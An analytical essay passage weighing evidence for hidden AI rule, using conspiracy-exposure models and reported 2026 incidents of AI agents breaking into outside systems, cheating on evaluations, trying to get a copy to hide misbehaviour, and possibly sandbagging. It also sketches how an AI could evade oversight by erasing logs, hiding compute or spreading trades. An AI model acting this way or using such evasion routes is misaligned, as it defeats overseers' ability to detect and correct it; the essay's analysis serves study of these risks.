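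She could reply that a hidden AI's aims are less mysterious than God's. Researchers who worry about AI often argue that an AI would probably seek more resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. This is reasonable and may justify giving A more weight than B. But companies and governments want more resources too, so evidence that somebody is acquiring them is only weak evidence that an AI is in charge.

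She could also borrow from the sceptical theists and reply that we can't expect to understand the aims of a superhuman mind. This makes the AI's aims safe from criticism, but it invites a serious objection, the global scepticism objection, which Jonbäck (2018) discusses in *Why Skeptical Theists are Not Involved in a Scenario of Olly-Style Deception*. If God may have unknown reasons to permit suffering, God may also have unknown reasons to deceive us. In Ian Wilks's example, the Sun might really orbit the Earth, and God might have arranged the astronomical evidence to the contrary as part of some unknown strategy.

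Stephen Law illustrates the objection with a man called Olly, whose projector makes perfectly convincing images. Olly draws a ball from an urn. If it is black, he projects an image of an orange onto your table. Otherwise, he puts a real orange there. If you know this but have no idea how many of the balls are black, you can't say how probable it is that the orange you see is real. Law thinks sceptical theists are in the same position about the whole world, since they have no idea how likely God is to have a reason to deceive them.

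A person who believes in a hidden AI with unknowable aims is in a similar position about everything the AI could fake. The rest of us are better off because nobody has discovered an AI that can do what Olly's projector does, whereas in Law's story you have discovered that he owns the projector.

Jonbäck thinks sceptical theists can avoid this problem by restricting their scepticism. They can say that God's reasons for permitting suffering may be beyond us, but deny that the same is true of reasons for deceiving us about reality. He justifies this restriction by appealing to the Judeo-Christian tradition, in which God wants people to explore creation and find out the truth about it, and to the common-sense belief that we aren't deceived about all of reality.

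Neither justification is much help to someone who believes in total concealment, because she supposes that the AI wants to deceive us, at least about itself. She can appeal to common sense to rule out deception about oranges and the Sun, but it is also common sense that people run governments.

Another argument about God shows what happens when you do specify the aims. J. L. Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. Such a relationship requires believing that God exists, so a loving God would let people lack belief only through their own resistance. But many people seem to lack belief without resisting God, such as former believers who would love to regain their faith. Schellenberg concludes that there is no such God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* reports, some critics reply that God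 may have unknown reasons to permit nonbelief, and others that we should conceive of God differently. Both replies protect belief in God from the argument by making it harder to say what a world with God should look like.

A believer in hidden AI rule has to decide how much to say about the AI's aims and powers. If she specifies them, her theory predicts some events better than others, and the events that happen may be ones it predicted badly. If she leaves them open, no election result, war or data centre can count against her theory, but none can support it either. She can make a more limited claim, such as that the AI would protect its electricity supply, but then she can expect only a little evidence, and she has to accept it when it goes against her.

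## How likely hidden AI activity is to leave traces

Failing to find a hidden AI ruler is stronger evidence against one if such a ruler would be likely to leave traces. There are general reasons to think large plots leave many traces, and one researcher has tried to calculate how soon such plots are exposed. But these arguments are about human plotters, and some don't apply to an AI.

### Why events are hard to erase

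In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis described an asymmetry between causes and effects. Events rarely have more causes than they need to happen, though death by firing squad is an exception, since any one of several bullets would have been enough. But nearly every event has more effects than an investigator needs to work out that it happened. When a baseball breaks a window, there is glass on both sides of the frame and a ball on the bedroom floor, and a neighbour may have heard the crash.

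Cleland (2002) argues in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* that researchers who study the distant past rely on this asymmetry. One of her examples is the asteroid that hit the Earth about 65 million years ago. Rock from that time contains far more iridium than usual, which could have come from an asteroid or from volcanoes. It also contains a kind of shocked quartz that volcanoes don't produce. Together, the iridium and the quartz convinced most geologists that an asteroid had hit. Geologists also generally agreed that failing to find the crater wouldn't count heavily against an impact, because the Earth's surface changes so much.

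In a passage that Boudry quotes, Cleland points out that a criminal has to erase each trace separately. Wiping away one footprint leaves the others, along with any fingerprints or flakes of skin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot leaves 50 traces and the plotters have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they destroy all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. With 10 traces, it would be about 60 per cent.

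Boudry concludes that large plots are hard to hide because several people have to coordinate over a long time. Al-Qaeda tried to conceal its preparations for the 9/11 attacks, but the CIA and the FBI together already had enough information to work out the plan. By about 9.30 on the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible.

The same example shows that a plot can leave traces without anyone discovering it in time. The two agencies were rivals and withheld information from each other, and the important reports were lost among many others. To discover a plot, somebody has to recognise a trace and connect it with the rest. Boudry thinks discovery is more likely in open societies, where whistleblowers risk less and may even gain from speaking out. He also suggests that digital technology has made secrets harder to keep, because most social events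 now leave more traces.

The spread of digital records may be less of a problem for an AI than for a human plotter. A burglar has to wipe each footprint separately, but an intruder with full control of a computer system might delete a log and its backup with one command. Fifty records on that system would then be little safer than one. Records are much harder to erase if different people keep them on different systems.

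Boudry also raises a problem for his own argument. We know only about the conspiracies that failed or later came out, so any whose plotters erased every trace are missing from the historical record. He still finds it significant that even American intelligence agencies and the Soviet secret police failed to keep some very embarrassing plots secret. Those failures are good evidence that power doesn't guarantee secrecy, but they don't show how often secrecy succeeds. One historian he cites attributes several discoveries to blunders, infighting and unexpected events, but an AI might make fewer blunders and have no co-conspirators to fight with.

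### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long conspiracies last. He assumed that any leak by a conspirator, deliberate or accidental, exposes the plot. If N is the number of conspirators, p is the chance that any one of them gives the plot away in a given year, and t is the number of years, then the chance of exposure L is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

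*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) explains where this comes from. Each conspirator keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks happen at random at that rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718.

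Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: PRISM, the mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic science. Grimes assumed that each plot had at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that.

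| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest rate, to be generous to conspiracy theorists. For a plot of 1,000 people, φ is about 0.0041, so over ten years:

L = 1 − e^(−0.041) ≈ 4 per cent

For a plot of 100,000 people, φ is about 0.336:

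L = 1 − e^(−3.36) ≈ 97 per cent

Grimes's abstract says that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but at his lowest leak rate, a plot of 1,000 would need about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. The abstract makes more sense if you accept his standard that a viable plot should keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent, which limits a ten-year plot to 1,257 people. The result also depends heavily on the leak rate. If the FBI case's leak rate is typical, a plot of 1,000 has an 89 per cent chance of exposure within ten years.

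The formula also contains an error that makes its estimates for the largest plots too long. As a probability, φ can't be more than 1, but a large plot could easily average more than one leak a year. So however many people are involved, the formula takes at least about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. For a suppressed cancer cure involving 714,000 people, Grimes gets 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) uses the same leak rate but counts in weeks, and a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees reaches 95 per cent in 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from the change of units. Correcting the earlier paper would strengthen Grimes's case, but the error is a reason not to take his dates literally.

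### The correction and the criticisms

Three days after the 2016 paper appeared, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out a different mistake. Some of the paper's curves rose and then fell as conspirators died. The curves were supposed to give the chance that somebody had exposed the plot by a certain date, which can't go down because an exposed plot stays exposed.

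Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this in March by adding up the risk over time as the number of conspirators changes. The results for a constant number, including the two calculations above, stayed the same.

Other readers in the same discussion objected that three cases are too few, especially since one leak rate is about 60 times the others. The editor who handled the paper replied that three estimates were better than none. That's fair, but the gap between 4 per cent and 89 per cent shows that three cases can't settle much.

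One of Hagen's (2022) objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* is that Grimes counts whole institutions. For a faked Moon landing he counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, when a few hundred might have been enough. This matters less if he overcounts equally for PRISM, which he used to estimate the leak rate, and for the plot he applies that rate to. If only one NSA employee in 100 knew about PRISM, the leak rate among those who knew was about 100 times higher than he estimated. If the same share of NASA employees would have known about a fake landing, that plot was 100 times smaller than he assumed, and the two errors cancel out. They don't cancel if a much smaller share would have known about the plot than knew about PRISM, which is the case Hagen has in mind.

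Hagen also denies that a leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 the technician Mark Klein alleged that the phone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data, and two NSA employees came forward before Snowden did. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. Someone who revealed a secret AI ruler would presumably face even more disbelief, so the first leak might not expose it. But a believer can't treat every unsupported confession as a suppressed leak, because people also make false confessions.

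The selection problem affects Grimes's data too, since all three of the conspiracies he used were exposed. If there were 300 similar plots and the other 297 are still secret, the true leak rate is far lower than his estimate. Grimes admits that using exposed cases may introduce a bias, but expects his generous assumptions to outweigh it. Hagen replies that nobody can know how many plots remain undiscovered. I think Hagen is right, and that Grimes's formula is better for comparing large plots with small ones than for predicting when either will be exposed.

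Dentith objects that the three cases don't fit the model, because Snowden, Peter Buxtun (who exposed the Tuskegee study) and Frederic Whitehurst (who exposed the FBI laboratory) discovered what other people were doing and weren't conspirators themselves. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since all three worked for the institutions involved.

### When the conspirators are copies of an AI

Suppose an AI rules through 1,000 copies of itself and no human knows. If N counts only people, then N is 0, (1 − p)^0 is 1, and φ, the chance of exposure, is 0 however many years pass. But the model covers only leaks from inside the plot, and Grimes notes that if conspirators never leaked, only outside analysis could expose them. So the model can't usefully estimate whether or how long an AI without human accomplices would stay hidden.

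You could count the copies as conspirators instead, but nobody knows their leak rate. It may not be zero, since a copy might make a mistake or answer a question too honestly. The formula also assumes that each conspirator's silence is independent of the others', but copies of one model in the same situation would probably all talk or all keep quiet. Copies that deal with different people, though, are in many different situations, any of which could lead to a mistake.

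The formula would apply again if the AI had human accomplices, but a few of them would add little risk of exposure. At Grimes's lowest rate, ten people have a 0.04 per cent chance of exposing a plot in ten years. Ross argues more generally that the likelihood of someone talking doesn't rule out small plots that don't need to recruit anyone else. An AI ruler would probably also be recent, so there has been less time for a leak. Over three years, the chance of exposure is about 1 per cent for a plot of 1,000 people and 63 per cent for one of 100,000.

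If outsiders exposed PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI laboratory, as Dentith objects to Grimes, then a plot can come out even when no conspirator feels guilty enough to reveal it. The same could happen to an AI that secretly ruled. It would still depend on people to install its machines, pay its bills and carry out its decisions, and they could notice something odd even though they wouldn't know what they were part of.

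Companies that run AI models can keep logs of what the models do, and so can the owners of any systems the models contact. An AI might be able to alter its own company's logs, but it would have to break into many more systems to alter everyone else's, and each break-in could leave new traces.

An AI also uses electricity, which the power company measures with a meter separate from the data centre's computers. A secret data centre would be hard to hide from its electricity supplier. But an AI running on a known company's machines might add little to the bill, and the bill wouldn't show what the computing was for.

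If the AI paid people to do things, the payments would appear in both the payer's and the recipient's accounts. It could avoid this by redirecting money that was already moving, such as part of a ministry's budget, but then somebody would receive less than they expected.

Victims of hidden AI activity have their own records and a good reason to investigate, but they are much less likely to expose it if they don't realise that an AI harmed them. For example, a company that loses a contract because an AI secretly influenced the decision will probably blame the official who approved it.

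Rival AI systems might also detect an AI that secretly controlled events, for example while checking a network for intruders. They would have no obvious reason to protect it, although it might persuade or sabotage them. This safeguard is weak if the supposed rivals are copies of the same model.

### The intrusions of 2026

AI systems broke into other people's computers in 2026, and some of the break-ins took months to come to light. The table lists the main cases revealed that summer and autumn. A dash marks a missing detail.

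| Intrusion | Date of act | Date discovered | Date disclosed | Who found or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
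| Google's Gemini, three cases | May | – | Confirmed about 19 September | – |

The attack on Hugging Face became public fastest, and Hugging Face disclosed it itself. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates OpenAI's own discovery to four days after that disclosure. So outsiders knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their coordination resembled a conspiracy, and it left a great deal of evidence. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored, a much more limited goal than controlling a country.

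The Medicare case was slower. OpenAI learned of it between six and eleven weeks after the act, and the Australian government heard between ten days and six weeks after that. Only the first delay is evidence of how hard the activity was to detect, because the second was a delay in passing on what people already knew. Anthropic's earliest breach went undisclosed for at least three months, and confirmation of the Gemini cases took about four months. Without discovery dates for either, we can't tell how long the activity went unnoticed.

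These cases show that an AI can do such things without the public's knowledge, but not how many cases remain undiscovered. As with Boudry's conspiracies, we can list only the ones that were exposed. Recent lists also make the delays before discovery look shorter than they are, because an intrusion from April 2026 that takes two years to discover can't appear on a list from that autumn.

Investigators might be able to estimate how many cases they have missed by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one team finds ten intrusions, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the intrusions, its eight imply a total of 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six are missing. This estimate would be too low if some intrusions were so well hidden that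 neither team could find them.

The 2026 cases are an even poorer guide to a far more capable system, which might not leave thousands of messages for investigators to read. Such a system would also have far more to hide, since ruling the world takes many more secret acts than breaking into a company. Suppose it needs 500 such acts and people have an independent 1 in 100 chance of discovering each one. The chance that they discover at least one is over 99 per cent. If the AI could cut the chance for each act to 1 in 10,000, the chance of discovering at least one would fall to about 5 per cent. Nobody can tell from the 2026 intrusions which figure is closer to the truth for such a system.

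## Evidence that could count for or against hidden AI rule

The 2026 intrusions show that AI agents can do serious things without permission, but a secret AI ruler would also need abilities that no public system has shown, computers to run on, and a way to hide its abilities from the people who test AI. Major events would also have to go its way more often than ordinary politics would explain. People can check each of these requirements to some extent, so a believer who accepts them is making a claim that evidence could count against.

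### Is any AI able enough to rule?

An AI that already secretly ruled would have to be able to plan over years, steer people without their noticing, and recover when its plans went wrong. If no AI rules, you would expect the best systems to do impressive work on well-defined tasks but struggle with long or vague ones. Tests in 2026 mostly found this pattern, though the systems are improving quickly.

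METR measures a model's ability partly by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR trusted none of these figures. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

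A believer can fairly object that OpenAI supplied those other scores and had the right to approve METR's text. But ruling the world would take much longer than even 270 hours, which is less than seven working weeks.

In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported a similar limit. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and governing differs from research, but an AI ruler would constantly face problems that nobody had defined for it.

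METR's November update points the same way, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on test design, newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

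In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark results overstate AI's abilities. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He has little data from Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence of acceleration.

### Could AI have improved itself past everyone's notice?

A believer might accept all this about public models and say that a secret one has become far more capable by improving itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled how that could happen. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Whether the process sustains itself depends on the product of these elasticities,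 which measures how much further improvement each improvement produces.

As a much simplified example, suppose each improvement leads to another half as large. A 10 per cent improvement leads to another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and the total levels off at about 20 per cent. If each improvement led to a larger one instead, the gains would keep growing. In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seemed to be getting stronger.

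Two months later METR published the results of 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

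METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best independent evidence so far about what AI a leading company has internally, and it shows people using AI to work faster. However, it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's staff saw the redacted material and were free to publish their main conclusions about risk. A believer who thinks that material contains evidence of a hidden AI ruler therefore has to add that the staff missed it or are part of the plot. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that the details could help competitors go faster. Any company with valuable trade secrets would probably redact them whether or not an AI secretly ruled, so the redactions have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

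METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers something closer to the first step of a takeover. It assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months. Companies could leave the exercise without public notice before approving the release of their information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

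A believer is left to claim that the AI ruler was built somewhere else, by people METR has never visited. Those people would have to be years ahead of companies that employ many of the best researchers and own much of the best hardware, without anyone else having repeated their work. This is possible, but it assumes much more than the claim that a company is keeping its newest model to itself.

The lack of a capable enough AI counts against hidden rule only until such a system arrives. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. Although he is a worried observer, he was still describing a possible future.

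### The gap between building an AI and announcing it

Companies have models that the public hasn't seen. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guessed that capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before companies announced them publicly. He also predicted that companies would keep AGI secret for longer while using it to speed up their own research.

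The Anthropic case fits his guess. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's study covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The first had existed for three to four months when METR's report came out. Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen, so a mild form of secret capability is now documented.

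An unreleased model nine months ahead of the public ones would be only weak evidence of hidden AI rule. Such a model would probably be better at the same sorts of work, perhaps by a wide margin if progress has doubled in speed. To rule, it would have to gain control of several rival governments after its first successful training run and before the next company caught up.

Humans also remain involved in Kokotajlo's scenario. He fears that a tiny group of executives and officials would control the AI, or wrongly think it was safe. He expects the company to bring in the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would be less likely to shut it down after a leak. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. A foreign government that discovered an AI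 running its main rival would have strong reasons to expose it or fight it. A believer in hidden AI rule can answer that the AI runs both governments, but that requires a second successful takeover.

### Where would the computers be?

An AI has to run on physical machines, so if one secretly rules, some computing power is doing work that its owners don't know about or are hiding. Large AI sites should have owners, customers and uses that roughly account for their size if no AI is in control.

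Training a leading model in secret would be the hard part. An AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes use. The site also needs large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which are visible in satellite images, and its operator has to buy the chips from someone.

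Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. If each copy needed eight chips, 1,000 copies would need 8,000 chips and about 12 megawatts. That could go unnoticed among the normal workload of a big data centre.

How much a failed search counts against hidden AI rule depends on where the AI is supposed to be hiding. As an illustration, if three independent checks, of satellite images, electricity supply and chip sales, had chances of 60, 50 and 40 per cent of revealing a huge undeclared site, they would all miss it only 12 per cent of the time. If each had a 5 per cent chance of revealing a small system inside a known site, they would all miss it 86 per cent of the time. Failing to find giant secret sites is therefore fairly good evidence that there are none, but it is little evidence against an AI that secretly uses a small part of a known site.

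An inspection from inside a company would be more useful. At Anthropic, METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause of the speed-up, so outsiders with enough access can sometimes check a company's figures. But METR was examining growth over time and might have missed a small share of machines doing something else.

The believer may therefore claim that the AI runs on a small part of someone else's data center instead of at a secret site. This makes her theory harder to test, but she still has to account for the people who trained the AI, probably at a large site.

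An unexplained computing site would count in favour of hidden AI rule, particularly if investigators traced its chips through front companies and found no government behind it. Even then, a secret military or commercial project would be more likely.

### Could the AI be fooling its testers?

The tests may find no superhuman AI because the AI is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To check for this, testers can compare a model's performance on an obvious test with its performance on the same task in ordinary use. They can also read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A third method is to train the model briefly on correct answers, since a model that was holding back may improve much more suddenly than one that has to learn the skill. This method works best when the testers already know the answers, so it would help least with abilities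 beyond any human's.

In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden information to get better scores. This misbehaviour points away from hidden AI rule, because a model trying to seem limited would aim for worse scores. The incidents that OpenAI reported give the theory more support. They included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents are evidence that a current model will sometimes try to hide what it has done, but not that it was hiding an ability to govern.

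METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have caught something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR treats the visible cheating as slight evidence against hidden, more serious misconduct, so it can consistently treat a sudden lack of cheating as slight evidence for such misconduct. This reasoning differs from that of the witch trials, where good and bad behaviour both counted as proof of guilt. METR also suggests resolving the uncertainty through deep access to a company's internal systems. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators examine whether a company's training might have suppressed evidence of worse problems.

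When a test finds no misbehaviour, the result is harder to interpret if the model may have known it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it knew it was being tested. Sol might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without saying so. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, which makes the first explanation less plausible.

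Suppose a model hides its abilities. Testers detect this in 60 per cent of test series that the model doesn't recognise as tests, and in 5 per cent of those it does. They also wrongly suspect an honest model 5 per cent of the time, so it has a 95 per cent chance of a clean result.

| Chance that the hiding model recognises the test | Chance that it gets a clean result | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
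|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.94 |

In the first row, a clean result roughly halves the odds that the model is hiding something, but in the second it hardly changes them. The believer is right that a clean result from a test-aware model is weak evidence against hiding, but it is not evidence for her claim. Her claim would gain support if a model did far better in ordinary use than in tests, across many skills, with no simpler explanation such as badly written test instructions. That would be strong evidence for secret capability, and a first step towards evidence for anything more.

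### Setbacks that a ruler should have prevented

A hidden AI's aims are unknown unless the believer states them, but the most common suggestion is that it wants AI to become more powerful and people to trust it. Several events in September 2026 seem to work against those aims. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given at that hearing, described METR's view of the risks.

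Suppose a year like 2026 has a 30 per cent chance of producing such a pause if no AI is secretly in control, and a 10 per cent chance if one is and wants fast progress. The likelihood ratio is one-third, so the pause would lower a 1 per cent credence that such an AI is in control to about 0.34 per cent.

A believer would naturally reply that the ruler allowed the pause, since a few small defeats would make people feel in control and do it little harm. The setbacks did turn out to be small, which gives this reply some support. Zvi reports that by November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

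But companies with competitors and investors also tend to keep their pauses short. If the ruler permits harmless pauses about as often as companies would have them anyway, the likelihood ratio goes back to 1 and the events aren't evidence for or against hidden rule.

The believer can make the theory easier to test by naming setbacks that the hidden AI would never allow. A lasting, binding international limit on AI training, with inspections, would be a good candidate. If governments adopted such a limit and enforced it for years, she would have to give up this version of the theory.

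Events could also support a believer in hidden AI rule if she predicted them first. Suppose she lists 20 forthcoming decisions in several countries, all of which experts consider even bets, and predicts that each will go the way that suits the AI. If the decisions were independent, she would get at least 18 right by luck only about once in 5,000 attempts. Such a result would need explaining, but she might be good at politics, or the AI's supposed wishes might match those of large technology companies, which lobby openly. She would also need to beat a forecaster who simply predicted what those companies wanted.

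### Searching for superhuman traders and gamers

In 2025, someone on an online forum proposed a more direct search. They had heard rumours that very capable agents were close, and wondered whether developers were already testing early ones in secret on the internet. If so, people might notice an anonymous investor who kept beating the market, a new gaming account with flawless tactics, or a programmer who published excellent code at all hours. The proposer wasn't sure the idea was sound.

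Another person replied that an agent trying to hide would not reveal itself by playing silly games. Even ordinary social media bots spread their activity over many accounts and write in different styles. Anyone looking for a superhuman investor would need trading records that are usually confidential.

The reply is convincing if the AI is a careful ruler, but the proposal was about secret capability. Developers testing a product may well be careless, and an agent can be brilliant at a game without planning to hide. So the search could find secret capability, but this would provide almost no evidence about who runs the world.

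Treating investment success or tireless programming as evidence of hidden AI would produce many false alarms. If a million investors each had an even chance of beating the market each year, about 977 of them would do it ten years in a row by luck alone. Tireless programming has become even weaker evidence since 2025, because anyone can now pay for an AI agent that writes code all night.

An AI that ruled secretly and avoided conspicuous success would still need money and influence. It could divide its trading profits among thousands of accounts so that none stands out, but the profits would still come from other traders, and a regulator with access to all the accounts might find that their trades move together. A believer can say that the AI takes only small amounts or gets its money another way. Both answers make the search less likely to succeed, but the first leaves the AI with less money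 to rule with, and the second implies another source of money that people could look for.

### How strong each piece of evidence is

The table compares each claim with its denial. "Weak" evidence changes the odds by less than a factor of two, "moderate" evidence by two to ten, and "strong" evidence by more than ten. The ratings are rough judgements. The last column is nearly empty because it concerns an AI that can stage any evidence about itself and whose aims nobody has specified. The final four rows describe findings that would support a believer's case but nobody has publicly established.

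| Observation | Secret capability | Hidden AI influence | Hidden AI rule, leaky | Hidden AI rule, total concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do the engineering but struggle with open-ended research | Weak against | None | Moderate against | None |
| Anthropic had better models than the public had seen | Strong for, in a mild form | Weak for | Almost none | Almost none |
| AI agents broke into outside systems, and some cases took months to emerge | Weak for | Strong for | Almost none | None |
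| GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour | Weak for | Weak for | Almost none | None |
| A model that recognises tests gets a clean result | Weak against | Almost none | Weak against | None |
| No known giant AI site without an identifiable owner | Weak against | None | Weak against | None |
| OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | Weak against, moderate if the ruler wants fast progress | None |
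| If found: a huge AI site that nobody can account for | Moderate for | Weak for | Weak for | None |
| If found: a model far more able in ordinary use than in tests | Strong for | Weak for | Weak for | None |
| If found: published predictions from the AI's aims that beat rival forecasts | Weak for | Moderate for | Moderate for | None |
| If found: independently confirmed records of an AI directing several governments | Strong for | Strong for | Strong for | Rules it out for that AI |

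## How much credence to give, and what to do with it

Estimating the probability that AI secretly controls events requires a prior, and it is hard to know where to get one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting last year's fires, but we have no set of other worlds in which to count how often AI secretly took control.

For an AI to rule in secret, many particular things must already have happened, so the fact that it either rules or doesn't is no reason to put the chance at 50 per cent. Equal chances make sense for the faces of a die because nothing about the die favours one face. Treating every claim about a secret ruler this way would also give a secret society 50 per cent and aliens another 50. If only one of the three can be in charge, their chances add up to 150 per cent, which is impossible. The answer also changes with how you list the options. If you list them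 as "leaky ruler", "perfectly hidden ruler" and "no ruler", hidden AI rule gets two-thirds instead of a half.

### Choosing similar cases

The usual alternative is to find a reference class, a group of similar claims, and see how often they were true. But the claim that AI secretly controls events resembles claims in several very different groups.

One group is alleged plots to rule the world. Suppose people have named 100 secret rulers, such as bankers and Freemasons, and nobody has confirmed any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases like this, estimates the chance that the next one is real:

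(confirmed cases + 1) / (all cases + 2) = 1/102

That is about 1 per cent. But if you gave each of the 100 rivals the same 1 per cent, you would be 98 per cent sure that one of them secretly ruled the world. The formula misleads here because it gives 1/2 when there are no cases, which is the 50 per cent shortcut again. It makes more sense to ask first how likely anybody is to rule secretly. If you say 1 per cent and divide it equally among 100 candidates, each gets 1 in 10,000. An AI may deserve more than an equal share, since we at least know that AIs exist.

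Someone more sympathetic to the claim might choose proven secret programmes, such as the Manhattan Project and PRISM, as the comparison group. That group includes only programmes that proved real, so you can't use it to estimate how often such allegations are true. You would also have to count the alleged programmes that turned out not to exist. If 1 in 10 allegations proved true (an invented figure), the starting probability of hidden AI rule would be 10 per cent. But governments ran the proven programmes, and none of those programmes replaced a government.

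A third choice is AI systems that acted without permission, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A list of documented incidents has the same flaw, because it includes only incidents that happened. Such a list makes hidden AI influence look almost certain, which is reasonable, but none of those agents tried to take control of a country.

The claim's starting probability can be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10 or close to certainty, depending on the comparison group. Much of the disagreement arises because each group resembles a different part of the claim, so it is better to estimate the parts separately. Secret programmes are evidence about whether somebody could hide a powerful AI, intrusions are evidence about whether it would act on its own, and failed plots are evidence about whether anything could control the world.

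### An estimate in steps

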